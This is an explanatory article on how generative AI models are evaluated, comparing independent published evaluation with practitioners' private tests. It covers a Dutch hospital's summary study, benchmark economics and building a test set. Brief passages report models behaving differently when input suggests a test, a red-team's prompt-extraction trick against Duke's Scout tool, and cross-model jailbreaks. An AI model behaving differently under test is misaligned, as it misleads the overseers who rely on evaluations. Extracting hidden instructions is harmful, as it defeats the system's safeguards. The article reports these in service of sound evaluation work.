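# Independent evaluation of generative AI models, and the argument for testing only on one's own terms

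## Who tests generative AI models, and how

Evaluating a generative AI model means giving it tasks and judging what it produces. A generative model is a program that produces text, code or images in response to a request; the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known kind. A model's developer, the company or group that trains it, adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model's output fits a vast body of examples, rather than writing rules for each task. Nobody can tell from those parameters whether the model will, for example, summarise a patient's record without leaving out an allergy, so people find out by testing it.

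Generative AI models are harder to test than older software. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that developers deliberately leave the uses of these systems open, so there is no complete list of functions to test. The same input can also produce different outputs, and it is hard to trace an output back to a choice about training data or design. They conclude that evaluators have to study how the systems behave in the settings where people use them.

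Developers and practitioners both do a great deal of this testing. Practitioners are people and organisations that use a model someone else built, in a product or in daily work. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes also test models, and usually publish their results. People disagree about whether practitioners should pay attention to that published work or ignore it and rely on private tests of their own tasks.

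The tests outsiders can run depend partly on how the developer distributes the model. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2025, the University Medical Centre in Groningen, in the Netherlands, compared discharge summaries by an AI tool with those its physicians had written. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in detail. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so its scores are out of date, but the procedure is still a good guide for a hospital that wants a model to summarise clinical notes.

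NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends defining precisely what will be measured before testing begins. "A good summary" is too vague, so the Groningen team split it into completeness, correctness and conciseness, and asked separately whether a clinician would trust the summary in routine care. The two main errors in this field are omissions, where the summary leaves out something medically important, and hallucinations, where it contains something the notes do not support. According to *CARE* (2026), a paper on catching both, published omission rates range from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in evaluations of whole patient encounters. Such different rates are hard to interpret without knowing what each study counted as an omission and which notes it used.

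An evaluator then chooses the tasks, either by using a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models) or by collecting new cases. The Groningen researchers collected their own. Of the 1,065 patients who left the hospital in one week, 300 had a finalised physician's letter to compare against. They excluded eight of these, six because generation had failed, leaving 292. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool would want to count those six failures.

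A model can score too high on a published benchmark if its training data included the questions or answers, a problem known as contamination. Groningen avoided this because the hospital's staff wrote the letters well after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Other evaluators keep their questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that does this, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

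The tester next decides on elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, settings and computing time used to draw out what a model can do. A clumsy prompt can hide an ability the model has. Polishing the prompt on the same cases that produce the final score can make the model seem more capable than it is, and NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends using two to five cases for a first look and 70–80% for tuning, and keeping 20–30% unseen until the end. A hospital with 300 notes would tune on 210 to 240 of them and report results on the remaining 60 to 90. The guide offers these shares as a rule of thumb, and a tester with a very large collection can tune on a smaller share.

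How hard testers should push a model depends on the question they want to answer. Someone looking for the limit of its abilities will allow it as much computation as it can use. OpenAI did something like this for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. The company wrote in a disclaimer on its blog that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort" (Fortune, 2026), where effort is the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. A hospital that plans to run thousands of summaries on a cheaper setting should not expect the same scores. In Groningen, the testers could not adjust anything because Epic, which supplies the hospital's record software, had picked the model and written the prompt. The study therefore measured the product as the hospital would receive it, which may fall short of the best GPT-4o could do.

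Because outputs vary, a careful tester runs each case several times. Groningen generated each summary once, with the setting for randomness (the "temperature") at zero. The researchers describe the result as a single deterministic output, which is too confident, since NAAIMES warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

The rule for combining repeated runs also matters. If a model leaves out a patient's drug allergy in one run out of ten, its average score on that item is 90%. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five includes the allergy is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, and the chance that all five include it is 0.9⁵, about 59%. A report could print any of these numbers, but 99.999% is the wrong one for a ward that will generate each summary once and act on it.

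Someone or something then has to score the answers. In Groningen, eight clinicians marked the summaries from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Two clinicians read each pair without knowing which summary a physician had written. The model's summaries were less complete (a median of 4.5 against 5), about equally correct and more concise, and the median total was 14 out of 15 for both. But both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 279 of the 292 cases and the model's in only 249, a difference that the total marks don't show and that a head of department would most want to see. The reviewers also rejected nine of the model's summaries outright.

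Rating scales for human-written notes do not transfer directly to notes written by language models. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) adapts an existing scale for physicians' notes because that scale did not account for language models' hallucinations and omissions. Clinicians' time is expensive, so many evaluators use a second model to mark the notes. NAAIMES accepts this practice if the tester checks the AI judge against human marks on a representative sample. This check is essential for clinical notes because AI judges tend to verify what a note contains and overlook what it lacks, a weakness described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

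Testers also need to read some of the raw output before they believe a score. The problems listed in NAAIMES include models that look up the answers online, providers that serve a degraded version of a model, and models that behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

Finally, a report should give a margin of error with each score, since a score is an estimate and the margin is not negligible for a few hundred cases. The report should also say what the score estimates. The hospital cares about accuracy on all the letters it will ever need, which is a different quantity from accuracy on the 292 letters in the test. NIST has developed a statistical method for estimating this broader quantity, which it calls generalized accuracy, and tried it on 22 language models and three popular benchmarks. The method also estimates how difficult each question is.

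### First, second and third parties

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluations on a spectrum of independence from the developer: first-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party under contract, and third-party independently. An outsider whom the developer invites belongs in the second category, even if unpaid, because the developer still decides who takes part.

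Developers usually test their own models. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Legislators have mostly accepted this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 legal and policy provisions in places such as Britain, Japan and Nigeria. Ninety rely on self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice.

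People in the industry use "third party" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, applies the term to outsiders who confirm a developer's own results, test its safety claims by other methods, or lend it expertise it lacks. By its account, developers engage these assessors at the times and depths the developers think most useful. Much of that work is second-party on the scale in *FLARE-AI*, so the label alone does not show how independent a study is. For this dispute, independent evaluation means third-party evaluation in which the evaluators choose the questions and decide what to publish.

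A practitioner such as the hospital is hard to place on this scale. It has no stake in the developer's success, so it is as independent as any university, but it tests to make its own decision and has no duty to tell anyone the result. It tests on its own terms, which means that it chooses the tasks, the data and the pass mark, and usually keeps the results to itself. The unpublished cases it draws from its own work form a private test set.

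### What each would test, and what each would publish

A developer has to serve all its customers, so it tests general abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, includes a health chapter with scores on HealthBench, a public benchmark of performance and safety in health, and HealthBench Professional, a companion benchmark for clinicians' uses. Astra scored 68.2 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional before adjustment for length. Long answers have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points to 64.7. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5 after the same adjustment. OpenAI published the card on September 3 and revised Astra's HealthBench values on September 22, after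 finding that it had misconfigured the tests.

All of this is useful, and the developer has published more than it had to. But the health chapter has no separate score for summarizing a long patient record, let alone one in Dutch or one full of a particular hospital's abbreviations.

The hospital would test that, along with matters no benchmark covers. For example, the innovation institute at Duke University's health system in North Carolina built Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patient records using commercial language models. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in seven specialties that preceded Scout's rollout. Staff finished their tasks in 37.6% less time with the tool, accuracy was not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand, and a manual check of 187 claims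 in its output found no fabricated content.

Security staff then spent four months trying to break Scout. They could not make it leak one patient's data into another's record. They did find that a character-substitution trick extracted more of its hidden instructions than its designers intended, and that an early version relied on the main record system to control who could see which patient. Duke fixed these problems and opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026. Duke also tracked the median cost per task, which fell from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August.

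Duke chose to publish its results, as research hospitals often do, but an ordinary hospital could run the same checks without publishing. Duke's category also depends on what is being tested. It is a practitioner with respect to the underlying language models, but it is the developer of Scout, so its favourable trial of Scout is first-party evidence.

A university group would ask more generally what kinds of error such systems make and how to detect them. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that omissions are now the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records. They built a detector that flags missing facts before a summary reaches the clinician, and applied it to 5,000 admissions at a large academic medical centre. They published the method and code but could not publish the clinical notes, which may contain protected health information. Other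 groups can therefore rerun the program, but not on the same patients' records.

Other academic work catalogues the models' errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examines summaries of 100 emergency visits by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The summaries were generally accurate but prone to hallucinations and omissions, and different types of error tended to appear in different parts of the text. Most individual errors had little potential for harm. A hospital could use such findings to decide which parts of a draft its clinicians should check most carefully, if the pattern holds for newer models.

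### Two meanings of "on their own terms"

The phrase "on their own terms" can refer to practitioners or to developers. Practitioners evaluate on their own terms when they judge a model only by their own tasks and disregard published scores. Developers impose their own terms when they decide which outsiders may test a model, when and with what access, and what they may publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns against treating evaluation "conducted on frontier company terms" as normal, arguing that this ties independent evaluation to developers' purposes.

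A practitioner who is asked to trust an outside study has reason to care how independent the evaluators were, which depends partly on the conditions that developers set. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) ties independence to control over a test's design and the resources it needs. By that standard, many outside evaluators have had limited independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found in January 2026 that most evaluators of leading models had only black-box access, meaning they could send requests and read the replies but could not inspect the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to take in embedded evaluators, which are outside organisations with employee-like access. Developers have much less control over the testing of open-weight models, since anyone who has downloaded the parameters can test them without asking.

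The hospital in Groningen set only some of the terms of its evaluation. Its researchers picked the cases, the questions and the raters, and Epic, the supplier, had no part in the analysis. But Epic had chosen the model and the prompt, and Mehri and colleagues could describe the prompt only in outline because its wording is Epic's property.

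## The case for independent evaluation

Supporters of independent evaluation argue that practitioners' private tests and developers' in-house tests leave gaps that outsiders who publish their work can fill. They do not ask the hospital in Groningen to stop testing summaries of its own patients' records. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, made this case in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025), a talk on a similarly titled paper by 34 authors. Weidinger and colleagues want a science of evaluation, with institutions to sustain it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent auditors inspect the leading developers. Miles Brundage, who runs the nonprofit AVERI, wrote it with several dozen co-authors, some of whom have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that assess AI systems.

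Between them, these and other supporters offer five arguments. A reader can reject one and still accept the rest.

### Developers gain from good scores

High scores bring a developer customers and investment. The developer also chooses the benchmarks, writes the prompts and decides which results to publish, and buyers can rarely tell whether it chose fairly. Someone with no stake in the results should therefore check its report.

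Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call evaluations "advertisements" as well as scorecards. They maintain a popular free program for running benchmarks and describe several ways to publish a score that is accurate but misleading. A developer can pick tasks that suit its model, use a prompt that raises its score, or report a single run with no margin of error.

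*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's abilities to a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge directly, such as a car repair. Buyers therefore rely on published scores, which gives developers more reason to raise those scores by any available means. Researchers have already documented manipulation of leaderboards.

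Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, add that a developer can also influence the test itself. In their model, a company can spend money on improving its product, tuning the product to the benchmark, or shaping which questions the benchmark includes. The return on shaping the questions rises with the stakes attached to the score. A benchmark's makers can favour a company without falsifying anything, by leaving out the skills its model lacks.

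The case for independent evaluation holds even if developers are honest. OpenAI misconfigured its own HealthBench tests, then found and corrected the error itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists other ways honest staff go wrong: close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and managers press safety teams to narrow a review or approve a model early to meet a launch date. The paper also describes how a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one without paying for thorough safety work, which gives it an advantage if buyers cannot tell the two apart.

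Developers still do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. Some outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped to test, so they also had a conflict of interest.

### Test results are a public good

Suppose 300 firms want to know how often a model leaves out important facts when it summarises long documents. A thorough test costs $100,000, and the answer is worth $2,000 to each firm. A firm that paid for the whole test itself would lose $98,000, so no firm pays. Yet the result would be worth $600,000 to the 300 firms together, six times what the test costs.

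If the firms split the bill, each would pay $333 and come out $1,667 ahead. But a firm that read the published result without paying would come out $2,000 ahead, so every firm has a reason to let the others pay. The result is what economists call a public good, because one firm's use of it leaves no less for the others, and once it is published nobody can keep non-payers from using it.

A testing company could sell the result instead, and would break even with 50 customers at $2,000 each. But it would have to keep the result secret from everyone else, which would shut out firms that could have used it at no extra cost and prevent other researchers from checking it. Supporters conclude that governments, charities or the whole industry should pay for such tests and publish the results.

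Esposito and Zhang put the problem into equations. They write *I* for the money invested in a benchmark, *B* for how well it then measures what it should, *V*(*B*) for the value of that to society, and *C*(*I*) for the cost. Society does best when investment continues until

*V*′(*B*) · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*),

that is, until a little more spending brings in exactly what it costs. A private producer receives only a fraction α of the value, so it stops earlier, at

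α · *V*′(*B*) · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*).

If α is one tenth, the producer stops spending when another dollar would still bring society ten dollars of benefit. The equations show that the producer spends too little, but the size of the shortfall depends on α, which Esposito and Zhang do not estimate.

Evaluation is also a recurring expense, because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. A question separates good models from better ones only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. Models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within eighteen months of its release. Harder replacements need scarcer experts. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for such work. The premium over a worker's usual hourly pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks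 than for the easiest quarter. This shows that difficult evaluation work is expensive, though micro1 has a commercial interest in presenting expert evaluators as scarce.

Weidinger and colleagues report that in 2022, a single run of HELM, Stanford's suite of benchmarks, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the HELM researchers use their models for free. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours.

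Weidinger and colleagues point to earlier public investment. Harvey Wiley, an American government chemist, tested suspect food chemicals on a group of volunteers known as the "Poison Squad" in experiments that lasted years. They argue that no team could have done this without a central agency's resources. Computing has a precedent in TREC, a series of shared tests for search systems that NIST runs. Economists later estimated its benefits.

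*Frontier AI Auditing* applies the same reasoning to buyers. Companies and government agencies could rely on one credible assessment of a model instead of each attempting its own, and those with little expertise would save the most. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading developers pay for assessments by each contributing about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10–50 million per company, to a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so that no assessor depended on the company it was testing.

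All of this assumes the shared result is useful to the firms. In the invented example, the test is worth its cost only if the average firm values the result at more than $333. A firm whose documents are nothing like those in the test might value it at zero.

### No company covers every language and use

Longpre praises developers' in-house testers but thinks they face an impossible job. He estimated in 2025 that about a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems, in tens of languages. A developer's team probably lacks a fluent speaker of each. Many faults are also visible only to specialists. A Dutch nurse might notice at once that a model has misread a ward's abbreviation, which an engineer in California would miss because the sentence reads fluently. Together, lawyers, doctors, journalists and ordinary users can examine far more than any one company's staff. Practitioners have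 the opposite limitation from developers, since they know their own tasks well but see few others.

Outsiders can also compare models from different companies. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, may work on models from several developers, but a developer that tests only its own model will not discover this. Johnson, policy director of the Knight Institute at Columbia University, writes in a summary of the 34-author paper that researchers often report a flaw to just one affected developer, or to nobody, partly because they lack legal protection. The paper calls for a shared system to pass such reports to every affected developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly expects auditors to carry lessons from one developer to the next.

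Developers accept part of this argument, though their association's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate".

Independent evaluation has gaps too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that independent researchers concentrate on popular American models, followed by Chinese ones, and pay much less attention to the rest.

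### People who never bought the model have no test of their own

Neither the patients in Groningen nor the family doctors who read the discharge letters chose GPT-4o. They had to rely on the hospital, which at least had strong reasons to look after them.

People affected by a model cannot count on its buyer to test for the harms they face. An employer that buys a model to sort job applications will want to know whether it saves time, and may never check whether it marks down applicants from a particular group. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image has no relationship with the company that made the image generator. These people have neither the access nor the money to run tests themselves. If anyone is to test on their behalf, it has to be someone other than the developer or the buyer, and that person has to publish the results, because private results would never reach them. *Frontier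 AI Auditing* makes a similar point about users, investors and policymakers, who live with outcomes they have "little ability to scrutinize or contest".

Reuel and colleagues looked at what developers and outsiders report on seven social topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and data labelers' working conditions. They examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They graded each for detail, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough information to understand the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

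The gap is large, but part of it probably comes from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped. The grades also measure how much a report discloses, so a detailed report of a bad test can score well.

The ten interviews in the same study help explain the omissions. One person at a commercial developer said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business figures, "or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental costs to avoid looking bad. Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. They can test a model for bias by sending it requests, but they cannot learn what its data labellers earned unless the developer tells them.

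Not every outside assessor will serve the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies instead. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

### Only published work can be repeated, disputed and built on

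Small choices in a test can change its result. Biderman and colleagues gave the same science questions to several open-weight models in two common formats. Mistral-7B beat Llama-2-7B by about 7 percentage points in one format (50.1% to 43.5%) and by about 30 in the other (72.4% to 42.8%). These models are old, but the lesson about method still applies. A reader who sees only one pair of scores, without the format, cannot tell how large the difference between the models is. Biderman and colleagues also cite a comparison of three programs that were all described as running the same benchmark, MMLU. The programs produced widely different scores and even ranked the models in different orders.

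People found these discrepancies because they had the questions, the code and the models. When a private test contains a similar mistake, only the organisation that ran the test can find it. Even if the test is sound, the next hospital has to build its own from scratch.

Weidinger and colleagues emphasise building on earlier evaluations. They want researchers to compare a model's scores before release with what happens once people use it, and then improve the tests. Suppose a model writes code that works, but programmers often misunderstand the code and misuse it. Researchers who learn this can add a test of how readable the code is. Many groups can make such improvements if they can see each other's methods and results.

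But publishing everything would invite contamination, so Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing the methods, the evaluators' qualifications and the checks for leaked questions. In their model, this improves a benchmark, but only because they assume that published questions leak into training and that open procedures make evaluators more accountable. Dave and colleagues ran a computer simulation of the AI market and found that keeping questions secret brought most benchmark scores closer to users' satisfaction but moved a few further away. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test on real benchmarks.

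### Where supporters disagree

Longpre sees outside testers mainly as a complement to in-house ones, adding more people and more kinds of knowledge. Brundage and colleagues also say that audits complement internal work, but they want auditors to verify what developers claim. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on information from the company to audits that could rule out serious deception by it. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Weidinger and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, care more about good methods and lasting institutions than about who employs the tester.

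Supporters also want different kinds of access. Anyone with an account can find and report the flaws that Longpre has in mind. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers such testing valuable but insufficient, and asks for confidential records, interviews with staff and access to the inner workings of models. An audit of this kind would help a buyer who wants an independent check on a developer, but the public might see only a summary or a redacted report, and other researchers could not repeat the work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, asks for both embedded evaluators with the same access as senior staff and broader access for outside researchers.

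Advocates of independent evaluation also disagree about what to examine. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on developers because a safer model improves every product that uses it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes certifying finished systems, together with the interfaces, company policies and people around them. Under either approach, a hospital that uses AI to write summaries would still need to test them. *Frontier AI Auditing* says high-risk settings also need their own assessments.

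### The factual claims behind the case

The five arguments depend on claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- Developers' published scores mislead buyers often enough to affect their decisions.
- Results from a shared test tell practitioners something useful about their own tasks.
- Shared, published evaluation has led to progress that private testing would not have produced.
- Outsiders find important faults that developers and practitioners miss, and developers act on what they find.
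- Practitioners' private tests overlook serious harms to other people.
- Outside evaluators have enough access, money and independence to do the job.
- Other researchers can repeat published studies of commercial models, and the findings stay relevant long enough to be useful.
- Outside studies help to explain why models succeed or fail, so that later work can build on them.

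## The case for testing only on one's own terms

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who studies software that writes text, describes an imaginary buyer called Susan in *We need better LLM benchmarks* (2025). Susan wants a model to summarise consultations between doctors and patients, but Reiter knows of no benchmark for that task. She turns to general summarisation benchmarks, but one of the most common, XSum, only tests whether a model can produce the first sentence of a news article. Her last resort is to assume that a model that scores well in question answering and mathematics will also summarise medical conversations well, which Reiter calls "a very dangerous assumption".

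Developers have published more health benchmarks since then, but the hospital in Groningen would still find no public score for discharge letters like its own. Practitioners who advise private testing would tell Susan to collect some real consultations and test the models on them.

### Public tasks are not the buyer's tasks

Benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to mark. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter points out that few people use language models to solve maths problems or answer difficult science questions, although standard benchmarks contain many of both. He cares whether a model can write to patients without upsetting them, but has failed to find support for a benchmark that tests this.

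Many people use models for programming, but even coding benchmarks match their work only loosely. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (2025), the programmer Edward Yang looked at the three coding benchmarks that Google highlighted when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. One used contest problems, another teaching exercises and the third bug fixes in existing code, but Yang asks models for many other things.

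In *My benchmark for large language models* (2024), computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes nearly 100 tests he built from requests in his own chat history, such as rewriting a Python function as faster C code. He types each question as he would on a working day because he wants to know what he will get without polishing the prompt.

### How a ranking can reverse

An overall score is often a weighted average:

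S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's score on task i, and wᵢ is that task's weight in the total, with all the weights adding up to 1. Suppose a leaderboard gives half its weight to maths. A firm mostly needs extraction, which means pulling particular facts out of a text, such as amounts and dates from invoices. It also writes some letters to suppliers and does a little arithmetic.

| | Model A | Model B | Public weight | Firm's weight |
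|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 90 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Writing | 80 | 80 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Extraction | 70 | 90 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total with public weights | 83 | 77 | | |
| Total with the firm's weights | 74 | 86 | | |

Model A leads by 6 points on the leaderboard and trails by 12 for the firm. Subtracting one total from the other gives

S_A − S_B = 20 × (w_maths − w_extraction).

Writing doesn't affect the comparison because both models score 80 on it. Model B is therefore the better choice for anyone who gives extraction more weight than maths. If one model were better at all three tasks, it would rank first whatever the weights, so the argument matters most for models with different strengths.

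Every leaderboard has to choose how much weight to give each task. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *SOYA*, argues that even a broad mix of tasks reflects a value judgment, because it favours models that do everything fairly well. Reiter found that of the ten benchmarks in HELM Lite, a smaller version of Stanford's HELM, seven tested knowledge through question answering, two tested maths and one tested translation. A plain average of the ten would give knowledge 70% of the weight and summarisation none.

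But the invoice firm may not need a private test to fix this. If the leaderboard publishes the separate scores, the firm can weight them itself and get 74 and 86. It needs its own test only if the public extraction score poorly predicts how well a model extracts data from the firm's invoices.

In *Minimum Viable Benchmark*, software engineer Atharva Raykar gives an example of that problem from law. Gemini 3 Pro came first on LegalBench, which resembles an academic exam, but 39th on CaseLaw v2, which looks more like legal work. On CaseLaw it did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from the previous generation. A lawyer who trusted a score labelled "legal" could have chosen the wrong model. Raykar cautions that Gemini 3 Pro's lead on LegalBench was not statistically significant and that CaseLaw may have faults of its own.

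*CoEval* (2026) describes a program that generates test cases from a written description of a task and ranks models on them. Across four new subject areas, three different models came first, so a buyer who used a single model for all four would have missed the top model in at least two. That buyer's model may still have been nearly as good as the winners, and four subject areas are too few to establish how well public scores predict performance on other tasks.

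### Developers cannot train on a test they have never seen

A developer can inflate a benchmark score without copying any of the benchmark's questions, as Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explains in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and developers now train models on tasks of this kind by rewarding answers the program accepts. A developer can make up practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's and train on them until the score rises. Karpathy wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks for this reason.

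Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the network equipment company Cisco, similarly told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Cisco built an internal benchmark for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them.

Nobody outside the invoice firm knows which invoices are in its test, and no developer gains publicity from a high score on it. The secrecy is imperfect because a firm that tests a closed model sends its questions to the developer's servers. Some of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of AI systems in commercial use, have contracts that forbid the provider from training on their data.

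Carlini published his tests, and he doesn't mind if a model has memorised an answer, as long as the answer is right. Publication doesn't always spoil a test. Simon Willison, a programmer, is known for asking new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison (2026) reports that Dylan Castillo asked seven models to draw eight animals on six kinds of vehicle, three times each, and found no evidence that any developer had trained its model for the pelican test.

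The risk of contamination is a reason to distrust tests with public questions, but not outside evaluators who keep their questions secret, as Reiter recommends.

### Practitioners deploy a whole product

A firm usually adds to a model a prompt, a way of finding documents, a user interface and software that passes data between them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that testing an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps, means testing the model together with the software that runs it. The same model can therefore do well in one company's product and badly in another's.

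Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. The interviewees tested their complete systems, and none reported running a broad benchmark suite on a product in use. One called such suites "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

In *Why Custom Evals Matter for Production LLMs*, Randal Olson describes an app he worked on that teaches young children the sounds of letters. The team collected more than 500 recordings from noisy classrooms and labelled each by hand. The app kept missing sounds such as /k/ and /p/ because the noise-reducing microphones had filtered them out. Better headsets solved the problem. No public benchmark of the speech model could have revealed this, since the fault was in the microphones. Olson now runs a company that sells evaluation tools, so he has a commercial interest in the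 lesson, but the example is still strong.

Some faults take days to appear. Wang (2026), in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, describes an AI companion that forgets a user's preference, after which the user gradually stops using it. A benchmark that scores one reply at a time will not catch this, but the company can see it in its own usage records.

### Only the user knows what an error costs

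Benchmarks usually count every wrong answer equally. Suppose two models each summarise 1,000 patient records, with at most one error in each summary. Model C makes 40 wording slips and leaves out one drug allergy. Model D makes 100 wording slips and leaves out no allergies. C is 95.9% accurate and D is 90% accurate. If a slip takes $3 of a clinician's time to correct and a missed allergy costs $20,000 on average, C's errors cost $20,120 and D's cost $300. D's 60 extra slips cost $180, so D is the better choice whenever a missed allergy costs more than $180.

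A leaderboard cannot weigh errors for everyone, because the same error can matter more to one user than to another. Von Csefalvay works in the drug and medical device industries, where he cares less about a 0.3% improvement than about which cases make up the 0.3%. A model that confuses a life-threatening side effect with a minor one is no use to him, however good it is at maths. Fortune (2025) similarly warns that aviation and healthcare need far lower error rates than benchmarks typically guarantee.

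The hospital still has to find the errors before it can judge how serious they are, and it would need a large test to catch a fault that occurs once in 1,000 summaries. It may also give too little weight to a missed allergy if most of the harm falls on the patient.

### A private test is ready when a new model appears

Published studies take time, and developers release new models every few months. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, proposed judging how seriously a firm takes AI by whether someone there runs each major new model through the firm's own benchmark the week it comes out (quoted in Willison, 2024). Yang estimates that running a personal benchmark on a new model costs a few dollars. Raykar reran his company's test as soon as Claude Opus 4.5 appeared, and confirmed that the model was better at checking whether software met its users' requirements.

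Anthropic, which sells models and benefits from quick upgrades, reports that teams with their own tests can upgrade in days, while others spend weeks on testing. Such tests can also show that an upgrade is not worthwhile. When OpenAI released a new audio model, Olson's team found it better on some sounds and worse on others, and decided not to switch.

Firms can also save money by testing models on their own tasks. *Your Specific LLM Task Requires a Custom Performance Benchmark* (Bhayani, 2026) argues that a small, cheap model may match a leading one on simple jobs such as sorting customers' requests. A general leaderboard tests harder work than the firm needs, so it will rank the small model lower.

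### Building a private test set

Many teams have no test set. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 15 of the 20 teams studied in depth relied on users' feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of a product. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 12 of whom began with informal "vibe checks". A test set takes more work, but Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start. Raykar thinks a team can make a lot of progress in a couple of hours with a spreadsheet.

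The invoice firm could start by sampling 50 real invoices, 30 at random and 20 that have caused trouble before. It should report the two groups separately. Yang adds a task to his benchmark only when a leading model has failed it. This keeps the test difficult but makes comparisons unfair to that model, because the other models' failures weren't selected in the same way. The random group avoids this problem. The sample should also include invoices with no due date, to check that the model doesn't invent one.

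Next, the firm needs a pass rule. Raykar suggests running a few cases and writing free comments on the output before choosing any measure, because people often discover what matters only when they see the results. The firm might decide that an invoice passes if the supplier, total, currency and due date are all correct and the model reports any missing item as missing. Anthropic considers a rule clear if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. It also recommends preparing a correct answer for each task to prove that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a right answer.

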